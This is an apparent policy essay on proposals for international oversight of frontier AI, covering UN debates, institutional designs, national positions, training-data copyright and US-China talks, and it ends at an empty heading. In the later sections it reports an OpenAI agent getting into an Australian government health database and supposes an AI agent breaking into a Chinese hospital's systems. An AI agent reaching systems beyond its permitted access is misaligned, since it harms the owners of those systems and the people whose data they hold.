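The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so the group is not limited to rich democracies. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of the day after the statement first appeared, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories could found an institution, but nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China, so the institution would have few large training runs to inspect unless one of those two countries joined.

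The leaders did not mention compute or training data, so citing their statement as support for inspecting training runs goes beyond what they wrote. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software by itself. An institution could test this on a finished model without entering a data centre.

On 23 September France convened the Security Council to discuss AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the early atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, a common system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, Xinhua reported. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do nuclear power, according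 to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing is a stronger tool than incident reporting because a licence can be refused. The nuclear comparison does not settle who should issue the licences, though, since national regulators license nuclear power stations and the UN's nuclear agency does not.

Amodei came closest to making the full safety case. He suggested that states begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check that others were keeping their commitments. He also asked for common tests of whether people could misuse a model or lose control of it, and for a system to notify states of incidents that matter for global security.

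Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Under that rule, somebody would have to judge the evidence before a training run starts. His requests for international action were more modest: common standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was a victim of the July attacks, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies or countries having it, and he warned against making decisions out of fear. China's ambassador also supported open-source models and warned against exclusive technology blocs.

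At the end of a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. At least one candidate for the post has called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

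The summit also showed that small states want something different from inspection. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a government should be able to cut off a model's access to its country in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect the buyer even if the buyer didn't know how the company trained the model. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, a form of benefit-sharing that might help Barbados more than a seat on an inspectorate's board.

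France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had stayed out of the September statement, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised ways to shut their models down, even during training, but they would follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which would also oversee them, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. These governments and companies were willing to accept common tests and outside evaluation, but they did not agree to an international inspector.

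### Why the UN's advisers held back in 2024

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had considered recommending an international agency two years earlier and decided against it. Its members thought the most pressing problems were that many countries had no voice, existing initiatives were poorly coordinated, and poorer countries lacked the means to act. The smaller bodies they proposed could begin to address those problems. The members also lacked an agreed scientific assessment of the risks, which the scientific panel was meant to provide.

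They wrote, however, that states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also acknowledged that a response that begins only after a threat has appeared may come too late.

Supporters of an agency can fairly say that the condition looks closer to being met in 2026, given the July incidents and how much of the world's compute is in two countries. But the Advisory Body did not set a measurable trigger, so governments can keep disagreeing about whether it has been met. The Body's reasons for starting small also still partly apply. Inspectors need a rule to check compliance with, and states have not yet agreed on how to test for loss of control.

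### Designs with weak and strong powers

Researchers have been more specific than governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues including Bengio, describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities, much as the UN's Scientific Panel now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them the compute and model access they need for safety research.

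Of the institutions Ho and colleagues discussed, only the governance organisation could become an inspectorate. They noted that it might struggle to write standards as fast as the technology changes and to persuade states to join. They also noted that the institutions' goals conflict, because a collaborative that spreads powerful models to more countries may also spread dangerous abilities. This is a good reason not to make one agency responsible for both sharing and restricting frontier models.

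*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a form of monitoring called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would audit states' regulation, and the states would regulate companies. If Brazil passed a law on large training runs and set up a regulator, the organisation would certify Brazil after checking that the law met the international standard and that the regulator applied it. It would not need to see a Brazilian company's code.

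Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified states would refuse to import goods from states without a certificate if the goods contain AI or were made with its help. They could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips and other inputs. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron similarly argued that agreement to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets.

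Strong sanctions can make up for weak inspection, provided that governments believe their trading partners will apply them. Suppose a government gains *g* if it breaks the rules unnoticed and loses *c* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Cheating has a negative expected value only when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *c*). With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, inspectors must catch more than 75% of violations to deter cheating. If sanctions raise the loss to 9, the threshold falls to 25%. However, if a country thinks a secret training run would give it a decisive lead, *g* may be so large that no plausible trade penalty is enough.

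In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield relies particularly on controlling access to chips. Countries would first regulate large training runs at home, for example by requiring advance approval and reports on how data centres use their computing power. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the very largest runs. That arrangement would be hard to present to China as neutral.

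Chip sanctions would put strong pressure on a country that imports all its AI chips, but the least pressure on the United States and China, the two rivals at the centre of the safety case. American companies design the leading chips, and China makes its own, though they are less advanced. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle threaten to cut off supplies to the United States, because American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but it is hard to imagine either doing so.

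The most demanding design is a treaty that limits training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one. It was written by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth the size of the largest runs in 2025, and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, a leading AI chip from 2023, would have to be in a declared place where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods would let developers train more capable AI within the limit.

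Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the draft treaty leaves a wide safety margin. That margin means inspectors would have to deal with many universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres, and companies would have to give up training runs of a size they already carry out. Whether that is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Burdens that may seem small to someone who puts the chance at one in ten will seem absurd to someone who puts it at one in a million.

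The table sets these designs beside the September statement.

| Proposal | What the body would check | What would happen after a violation | Compute or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 countries and the Commission | Left open, apart from enabling verification | States would meet when a model crosses a threshold | Neither by name |
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Perhaps whether countries follow its standards | Left largely to states | Either |
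| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | States' laws and regulators | Loss of the certificate, then trade restrictions | Either, with chips as one sanction |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | States' regulation of large training runs | No imports of advanced chips | Compute |
| Compute cap (Scher and colleagues) | Chips and training runs directly | A response by the treaty's members | Compute |

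A body that certifies states could also ask whether their regulators check training data, for instance whether developers filter out the most dangerous biology. A chip agency or a compute cap would not address data, because counting FLOP does not show whether a model was trained on children's stories or virology papers.

### How certifying states works in aviation

Trager and colleagues took civil aviation as one of their models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, does not inspect airlines. Under the 1944 convention that created it, each state certifies its own aircraft and pilots, and other states recognise those certificates if the rules behind them meet minimum international standards. A pilot with a Kenyan licence can therefore land a Kenyan airliner in Paris without taking a French exam.

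Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether each state meets its aviation safety obligations. Its auditors ask several hundred standard questions, including whether the country has an aviation law, whether it employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors follow up on the problems they find. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. If the auditors find a serious danger that the state does not correct in time, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

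In Thailand, for example, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that the country's regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them, and ICAO published its concern in June 2015. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes. In December, after its own assessment, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines qualify again. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

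The pressure came from international airlines' need to land in other countries. The comparison works fairly well for companies that sell AI services abroad, because they depend on foreign governments in a similar way. But a government that trains a model for its own intelligence service needs no foreign customers. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, so it would leave out some of the training runs that a rival would most like to know about.

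Aviation also shows that an audit of a state can miss a failure inside a company. The United States had done well in ICAO's audits, but its regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The danger is at least as great in AI, where developers still set their own risk thresholds. China grounded the 737 MAX within a day of the second crash, and many other countries followed before the United States did. They acted on their own authority, without waiting for ICAO.

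## The case for keeping oversight with national governments

The governments that grounded the 737 MAX acted under their own aviation laws and answered to their own citizens for the decision. Some governments want control of AI to stay national in the same way. Not all of them oppose regulation, but they argue that each state should write and enforce the rules for the companies and data centres on its territory, and that no international body should have authority over either.

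### The American and Russian positions

The United States holds this view most firmly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the UN transcript. He preferred to rely on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". In September 2026 he warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

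The United States has objected even to UN bodies that cannot regulate anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the UN summary of the meeting, the American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind". WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The Panel may not prescribe policy, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow it.

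The United States took a different position in March 2024, when it proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI that more than 100 countries co-sponsored. Vice President Kamala Harris said in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024) that AI "requires global action". The current administration is still open to some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that it had not decided how to proceed.

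Russia also wants states to decide on controls, though it views the UN more favorably. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the Security Council in September 2026 that human control is the main way to reduce AI's risks and that each state decides what form that control takes, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). His examples included limits on the types of target and on where and how long a system operates. Those are rules for weapons, so his statement can't easily be read as a policy on training runs. However, he did say that states should check algorithms and data sets for errors.

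Repkin wanted international talks on AI to take place between governments and by consensus. Russia also introduced the draft resolution on AI governance that divided a General Assembly committee in November. The draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, left out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Under a consensus rule any government can block a result, so Russia can protect its freedom of action by taking part in the talks about as well as the United States can by staying out.

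### Four arguments for national control

Elected governments answer to voters, unlike international agencies. Whoever oversees training data has to choose between people, such as novelists, who want companies to take less of it and people who need them to take more. If a government sides with the novelists, voters can remove it and its successor can repeal the law. Voters cannot remove the head of a UN agency, and amending a treaty takes the agreement of many other governments. Whatever one thinks of the result, American policy has changed since 2024 because voters elected a different president.

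This argument does not apply to people whose government holds no free elections. It is also weaker for people who use AI from foreign companies. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them are outside the United States. Very few of those outside the country can vote for the officials who oversee the companies.

Another argument is that no state will open its AI to rivals, because AI is a military and economic asset. The American representative told the General Assembly that such technologies would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Russia's representative had called AI a crucial element of national security for any state. An inspector who can tell what a group of chips is doing may also learn how advanced its owner's AI is, information the inspector's own government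 would want.

UN votes give this case some support, since a government can sincerely want rules for companies and still refuse them for its own weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, although it had supported a similar one the year before. Another resolution, which called for human control over AI in nuclear command systems, passed in committee by 118 votes to 9. The UN record lists France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia among the nine. Less than a year later, France asked the Security Council for international regulation of AI.

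Those votes do not show that states would keep inspectors out of commercial data centres. But commercial and military computing are hard to separate, because the same chips can train a translation model one month and a targeting system the next. Data is easier to separate, since a collection of novels and web pages is not a military secret, while an intelligence agency's intercepted messages are.

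Supporters of national control also argue that one global mistake is worse than many local ones. Kratsios fears that excessive caution could hold back AI as he thinks it held back nuclear power, which he described as "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. But countries made different choices about nuclear power. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in 2023, and each can compare its results with the other's.

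Suppose any authority has a 20% chance of choosing a bad rule. A single world authority would then have a 20% chance of imposing a bad rule on everyone. If five countries choose independently, the chance that all five choose badly is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. On average, just as many people would live under bad rules, but at least one country would nearly always have a better rule that the others could copy.

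The result reverses if one country's mistake can harm all the others, because the probability that at least one of the five gets it wrong is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Both calculations exaggerate the difference, since real governments copy one another. Still, the argument supports national rules on paying authors, where most of the harm from a bad rule stays within the country, but counts against relying on national rules alone for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

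One advantage of national oversight is speed. Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* (2023) predicted that a global regulator or treaty would take much longer than legislation in the US Congress. Some governments had already acted by then. China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had a final version in force by August. The rules require developers to use lawful sources of training data and get consent for personal information. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting them for training. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with several changes, including a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. UN members asked for a working group on data governance in September 2024, and two years later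 it was still drafting its report.

China and Italy moved quickly because their officials could act without waiting for a new law. Speed and accountability to voters are both advantages of national action, but a government does not always have both. Officials in China, for example, do not face competitive elections.

### How four jurisdictions treat copying for training

Copyright is a good test of national control because governments have already chosen different rules. One example is a company that copies a photographer's pictures from a public website to train a commercial image model.

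In the United States the answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two California judges found in favour of AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The photographer would therefore have to sue to find out, and so far American judges rather than elected politicians have made the rule.

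The European Union lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable so that crawlers can detect it. A photographer can add such a signal to her own site, but a crawler may still find her picture on a fan's page without one.

Japan's exception is broader. Since 2019 its law has allowed people to copy works for purposes other than enjoying them, including commercial data analysis, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. The exception might not cover a company that copied a database sold for analysis. The photographer would probably have no claim, and she could not opt out.

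An Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025. It would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and the owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to creators. Our photographer could sue in America or opt out in Europe. She could do little in Japan, and she might receive a payment in India if it adopts the proposal.

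Differences between national systems have some value, because within a few years it may be possible to see which system pays creators more and which gives developers better data. National law can also secure large payments. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle American claims over pirated books. That is 150 times what a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay in a year at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1%. However, the settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and it covered only those registered with the US Copyright Office. Many foreign authors got nothing because they had never registered theirs.

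### Whether companies exploit the differences

Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so a company may be able to choose which country's law applies by choosing where to put its servers. British law has no general copyright exception for commercial AI training, but this did little to help Getty Images when it sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court over a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. In November that year the judge also ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy.

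There is little evidence, though, that developers choose a country for its copyright law. If they did, Japan's lenient law should have attracted a large share of the world's training, but all countries other than the United States and China together hold about 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Chips, electricity and investment seem to matter much more. Copyright law could still influence where training happens, because a company can rent servers in a more lenient country without moving its head office or engineers.

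Governments can close part of the gap by regulating companies that sell in their markets. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends this requirement to models trained elsewhere, though lawyers disagree about how far a preamble is binding. India's proposed charge would depend on revenue, so a company could not avoid it by moving its servers. Differences between national rules therefore look reasonably healthy for the EU and India. Malawi could pass either rule, but a developer might respond by no longer serving the country.

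Companies that operate worldwide face different rules, costs and expectations from country to country, as Axios (2025) pointed out. A large developer can hire lawyers in each market, but a small one may have to operate in only a few.

American officials are also less relaxed about other countries' choices than Kratsios's speeches suggest. In April 2026 Helberg told an audience in Brussels that EU regulation was pushing American companies out and leaving Europe with a technology lag that would take years to reverse, Nextgov reported. He can call the rules unwise, but if AI governance must be local, Europeans are entitled to decide that the lag is worth it.

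### American control of chips, and three bills in Congress

National governments have much more power over compute, at least in the country whose companies design the chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Earlier export controls mainly restricted where chips could be sent, so Chinese developers could get round them by renting time on NVIDIA chips in other countries.

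Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No international body could do anything comparable today. However, the rule concerns who uses the chips and has little to do with how carefully they train a model. An American developer could do the same training run on the same chips without this licence. The rule also does not cover Moonshot's training data.

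Control over American developers is much less advanced. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

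The proposals differ in how far they go beyond that. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law on January 1, 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

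For now, the federal government relies on companies' cooperation for much of this. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit models before release so that officials can check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. The argument from speed therefore holds for American chip exports but, so far, is weaker for American training runs.

Any of the three bills would still help people who want international oversight. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify states' regulation, which requires states to have regulators. American evaluators could also see things inside American companies that Congress would be unlikely to let a foreign inspector see.

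### Harm abroad, states without developers, and treaties

The Center on International Cooperation reports that on the day of the Security Council's meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister told the public that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can investigate the intrusion and tighten its own security, but it had no authority over how an American company trained and tested the agent. Better American law might have prevented the incident, but Australians would then depend on Congress to pass it. When one country's safety depends on another's laws in this way, the drawbacks of separate national rules outweigh the benefits.

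Most countries also host no leading developer, so power over domestic training gives them almost nothing to regulate. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked the Security Council in 2025 for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power", according to the UN summary. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Italy's action against ChatGPT shows that a country without a frontier developer can still get a product changed, but Italy had the leverage of 59 million fairly prosperous consumers and EU privacy law.

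Kratsios offers these countries "sovereign AI", under which they would buy American chips and models, adapt the models to local languages, and keep sensitive data at home. This gives them real control over data, since a health ministry that keeps patient records on its own servers can decide who trains on them. The offer gives them less control over compute than it suggests. In February Kratsios said of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours," but under the November rule the owner of a data centre full of American chips may need Washington's permission before renting them to a Chinese customer.

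Sovereignty by itself does not count against a treaty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation, because the right to make such commitments is part of being sovereign. Spain's representative made a similar point when he told the General Assembly that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Germany had little choice about signing at Versailles, though, and a small country that needs chips might have little choice about signing an AI treaty.

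A treaty limits what the next government can do, which is a drawback if accountability to voters is the main concern. But that limit is also why a rival might believe the promise. China has little reason to slow its companies in exchange for an American commitment that the next president can quickly cancel. Many treaties compromise by letting a state leave after a period of notice, so voters can still change course and the other side gets some warning.

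The United States has made this kind of bargain before, including in the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 Trump promised an AI system to help verify that convention, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. But the convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them.

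## The case for smaller groups of states and for several venues

Some people would start international rules with the few governments that host the largest developers, or with a group that already agrees on what to do, and keep the UN for tasks that need every country. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Friederike Schüür wants the UN to concentrate on cross-border problems and leave the rest to national governments, regional bodies and industry.

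Small groups also find it easier to agree. If each state independently had a 98% chance of accepting a text, and any state could block it, two states would agree 96% of the time, 21 states 65% and 193 states only 2%. The actual gap is smaller because governments influence one another and the General Assembly can vote by majority. But a majority vote does little to make the outvoted states comply.

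This reasoning applies better to computing power than to training data. Two countries hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a deal between them would cover most large training runs. Training data is spread more widely, since it includes medical records, novels and other text from many countries and languages. A small group of states could still regulate the companies that collect data, because few companies train large models, but its rules would also govern the property and private lives of people outside the group.

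### What one central body gains and risks

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other treaties to ask how much of AI governance one institution should handle. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is near the centralised end, since the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, and environmental policy is near the other, with hundreds of separate agreements.

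A central body has more authority. The WTO has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Where nobody has that authority, agreements can work against each other. To protect the ozone layer, countries in the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and took decades to correct this. Rules on training data could conflict in a similar way if one body told developers to keep full records of their sources and another told them to delete all personal data.

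A single body is also cheaper to run and to attend. A foreign ministry with two people working on technology cannot cover meetings in Geneva, New York, Strasbourg and Shanghai, and each additional secretariat competes for the same scarce machine-learning experts.

The main drawback of negotiating with many countries is the time it takes. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the talks that began in 1986. That is about 3.3 percentage points a month compared with 0.4, though the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance kept halving every eight months, a threshold chosen at the start of an 11-year process would be about 90,000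 times too high by the end. The trend may not last that long, but a treaty that set a fixed FLOP threshold would clearly become outdated.

Cihon and colleagues call such institutions brittle, because the features that make them stable also make them hard to change. They suggest periodic renegotiation, clauses that expire, and modules that states can add later. For instance, a compute treaty could let a technical committee revise the threshold every year.

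A central body must also choose between broad membership and demanding rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. An AI agency that needed American and Chinese membership would face the same pressure to require little of its members.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be worthwhile, but that a bad one which nobody could replace might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They wanted researchers to monitor whether existing venues conflicted, cooperated and filled gaps on their own.

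Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in the journal *International Affairs* in 2024 that rivalry between states made a strong new institution unrealistic, and that governments would do better to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. Governments have mostly added more bodies. The universal process has been faster than the Kyoto example suggests, since UN members agreed to create the Scientific Panel in September 2024 and had its preliminary report 22 months later. But the Panel has no powers over anyone, so its creation is weak evidence of how long states would take to agree on inspectors.

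### The arrangement between the United States and China

A group of states can be useful with only two members. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, the first in two years. They added an alert system when Xi visited Washington in September.

The published terms of the U.S.-China agreement are short. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments will meet to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still uses the term AI.

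Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had put the proposal to Chinese officials, later said the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list that topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had explained by mid-November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should follow an alert.

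Even so, a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether the American government had sent it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told ThePrint that results would probably be limited but joint monitoring of incidents would be an important start.

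The AI incident alert system that the United States has proposed to China would cover the two countries with most of the computing power, but neither would have to tell the other anything about its computing power. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the published terms do not mention training data or the size of training runs, and the United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal. As oversight, the system would serve to pool knowledge and perhaps to monitor. It would also give third countries no claim to a warning. Australia, for example, would have had none when OpenAI's agent got into one of its government systems in June 2026.

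The two sides have so far avoided the issues on which the growth of the talks depends. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open-source models, Chinese access to American models and the later inclusion of other countries. It also notes that the Americans sent technical experts to the two sides' previous meeting, in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

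Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the United States and China should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Trump seems open to doing so through a bilateral deal. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is a fairly strong argument for starting with the two countries if the goal is to have the United States take part soon.

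### China's position and its organisation in Shanghai

China objects to small groups in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides hold back progress and especially harm smaller states, Xinhua reported. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and called for common ground on national strategies, rules and technical standards.

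Fu returned to the subject in the Council two months later. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he defends every country's right to peaceful technology and criticises governments that stretch the idea of national security and erect "technological barriers". This reads as a complaint about American chip controls. China is therefore asking for freer access to compute, which is different from asking an international body to monitor how countries use it. Neither report of Fu's remarks includes a call for inspections of data centres or training data.

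China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, international cooperation, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

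Those are aims, and Xinhua's summary of the agreement describes no power to inspect, set binding rules or punish. Russia's membership also suggests that WAICO lacks such powers, since the Russian government insists that states decide on controls at home. WAICO appeals to members more for what they might receive. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) emphasizes technology transfer and development, and most signatories are low- or middle-income countries. The same article quotes an estimate by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Even 1,000 leading chips from 2023, working as one cluster, would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A government with so little computing power may reasonably care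 more about getting chips than about who inspects them.

A preference for the UN is hard to reconcile with a new organisation outside it. Chinese officials can point out that WAICO is open to all states, and that António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But WAICO's 29 states are only 15% of the UN's members, and neither the United States nor the European Union is likely to let an organisation in Shanghai write its rules. Still, states can work with more than one group. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO in July and in September joined the 21 countries that called for tighter control of frontier models.

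### Safety institutes, the Council of Europe and the G20

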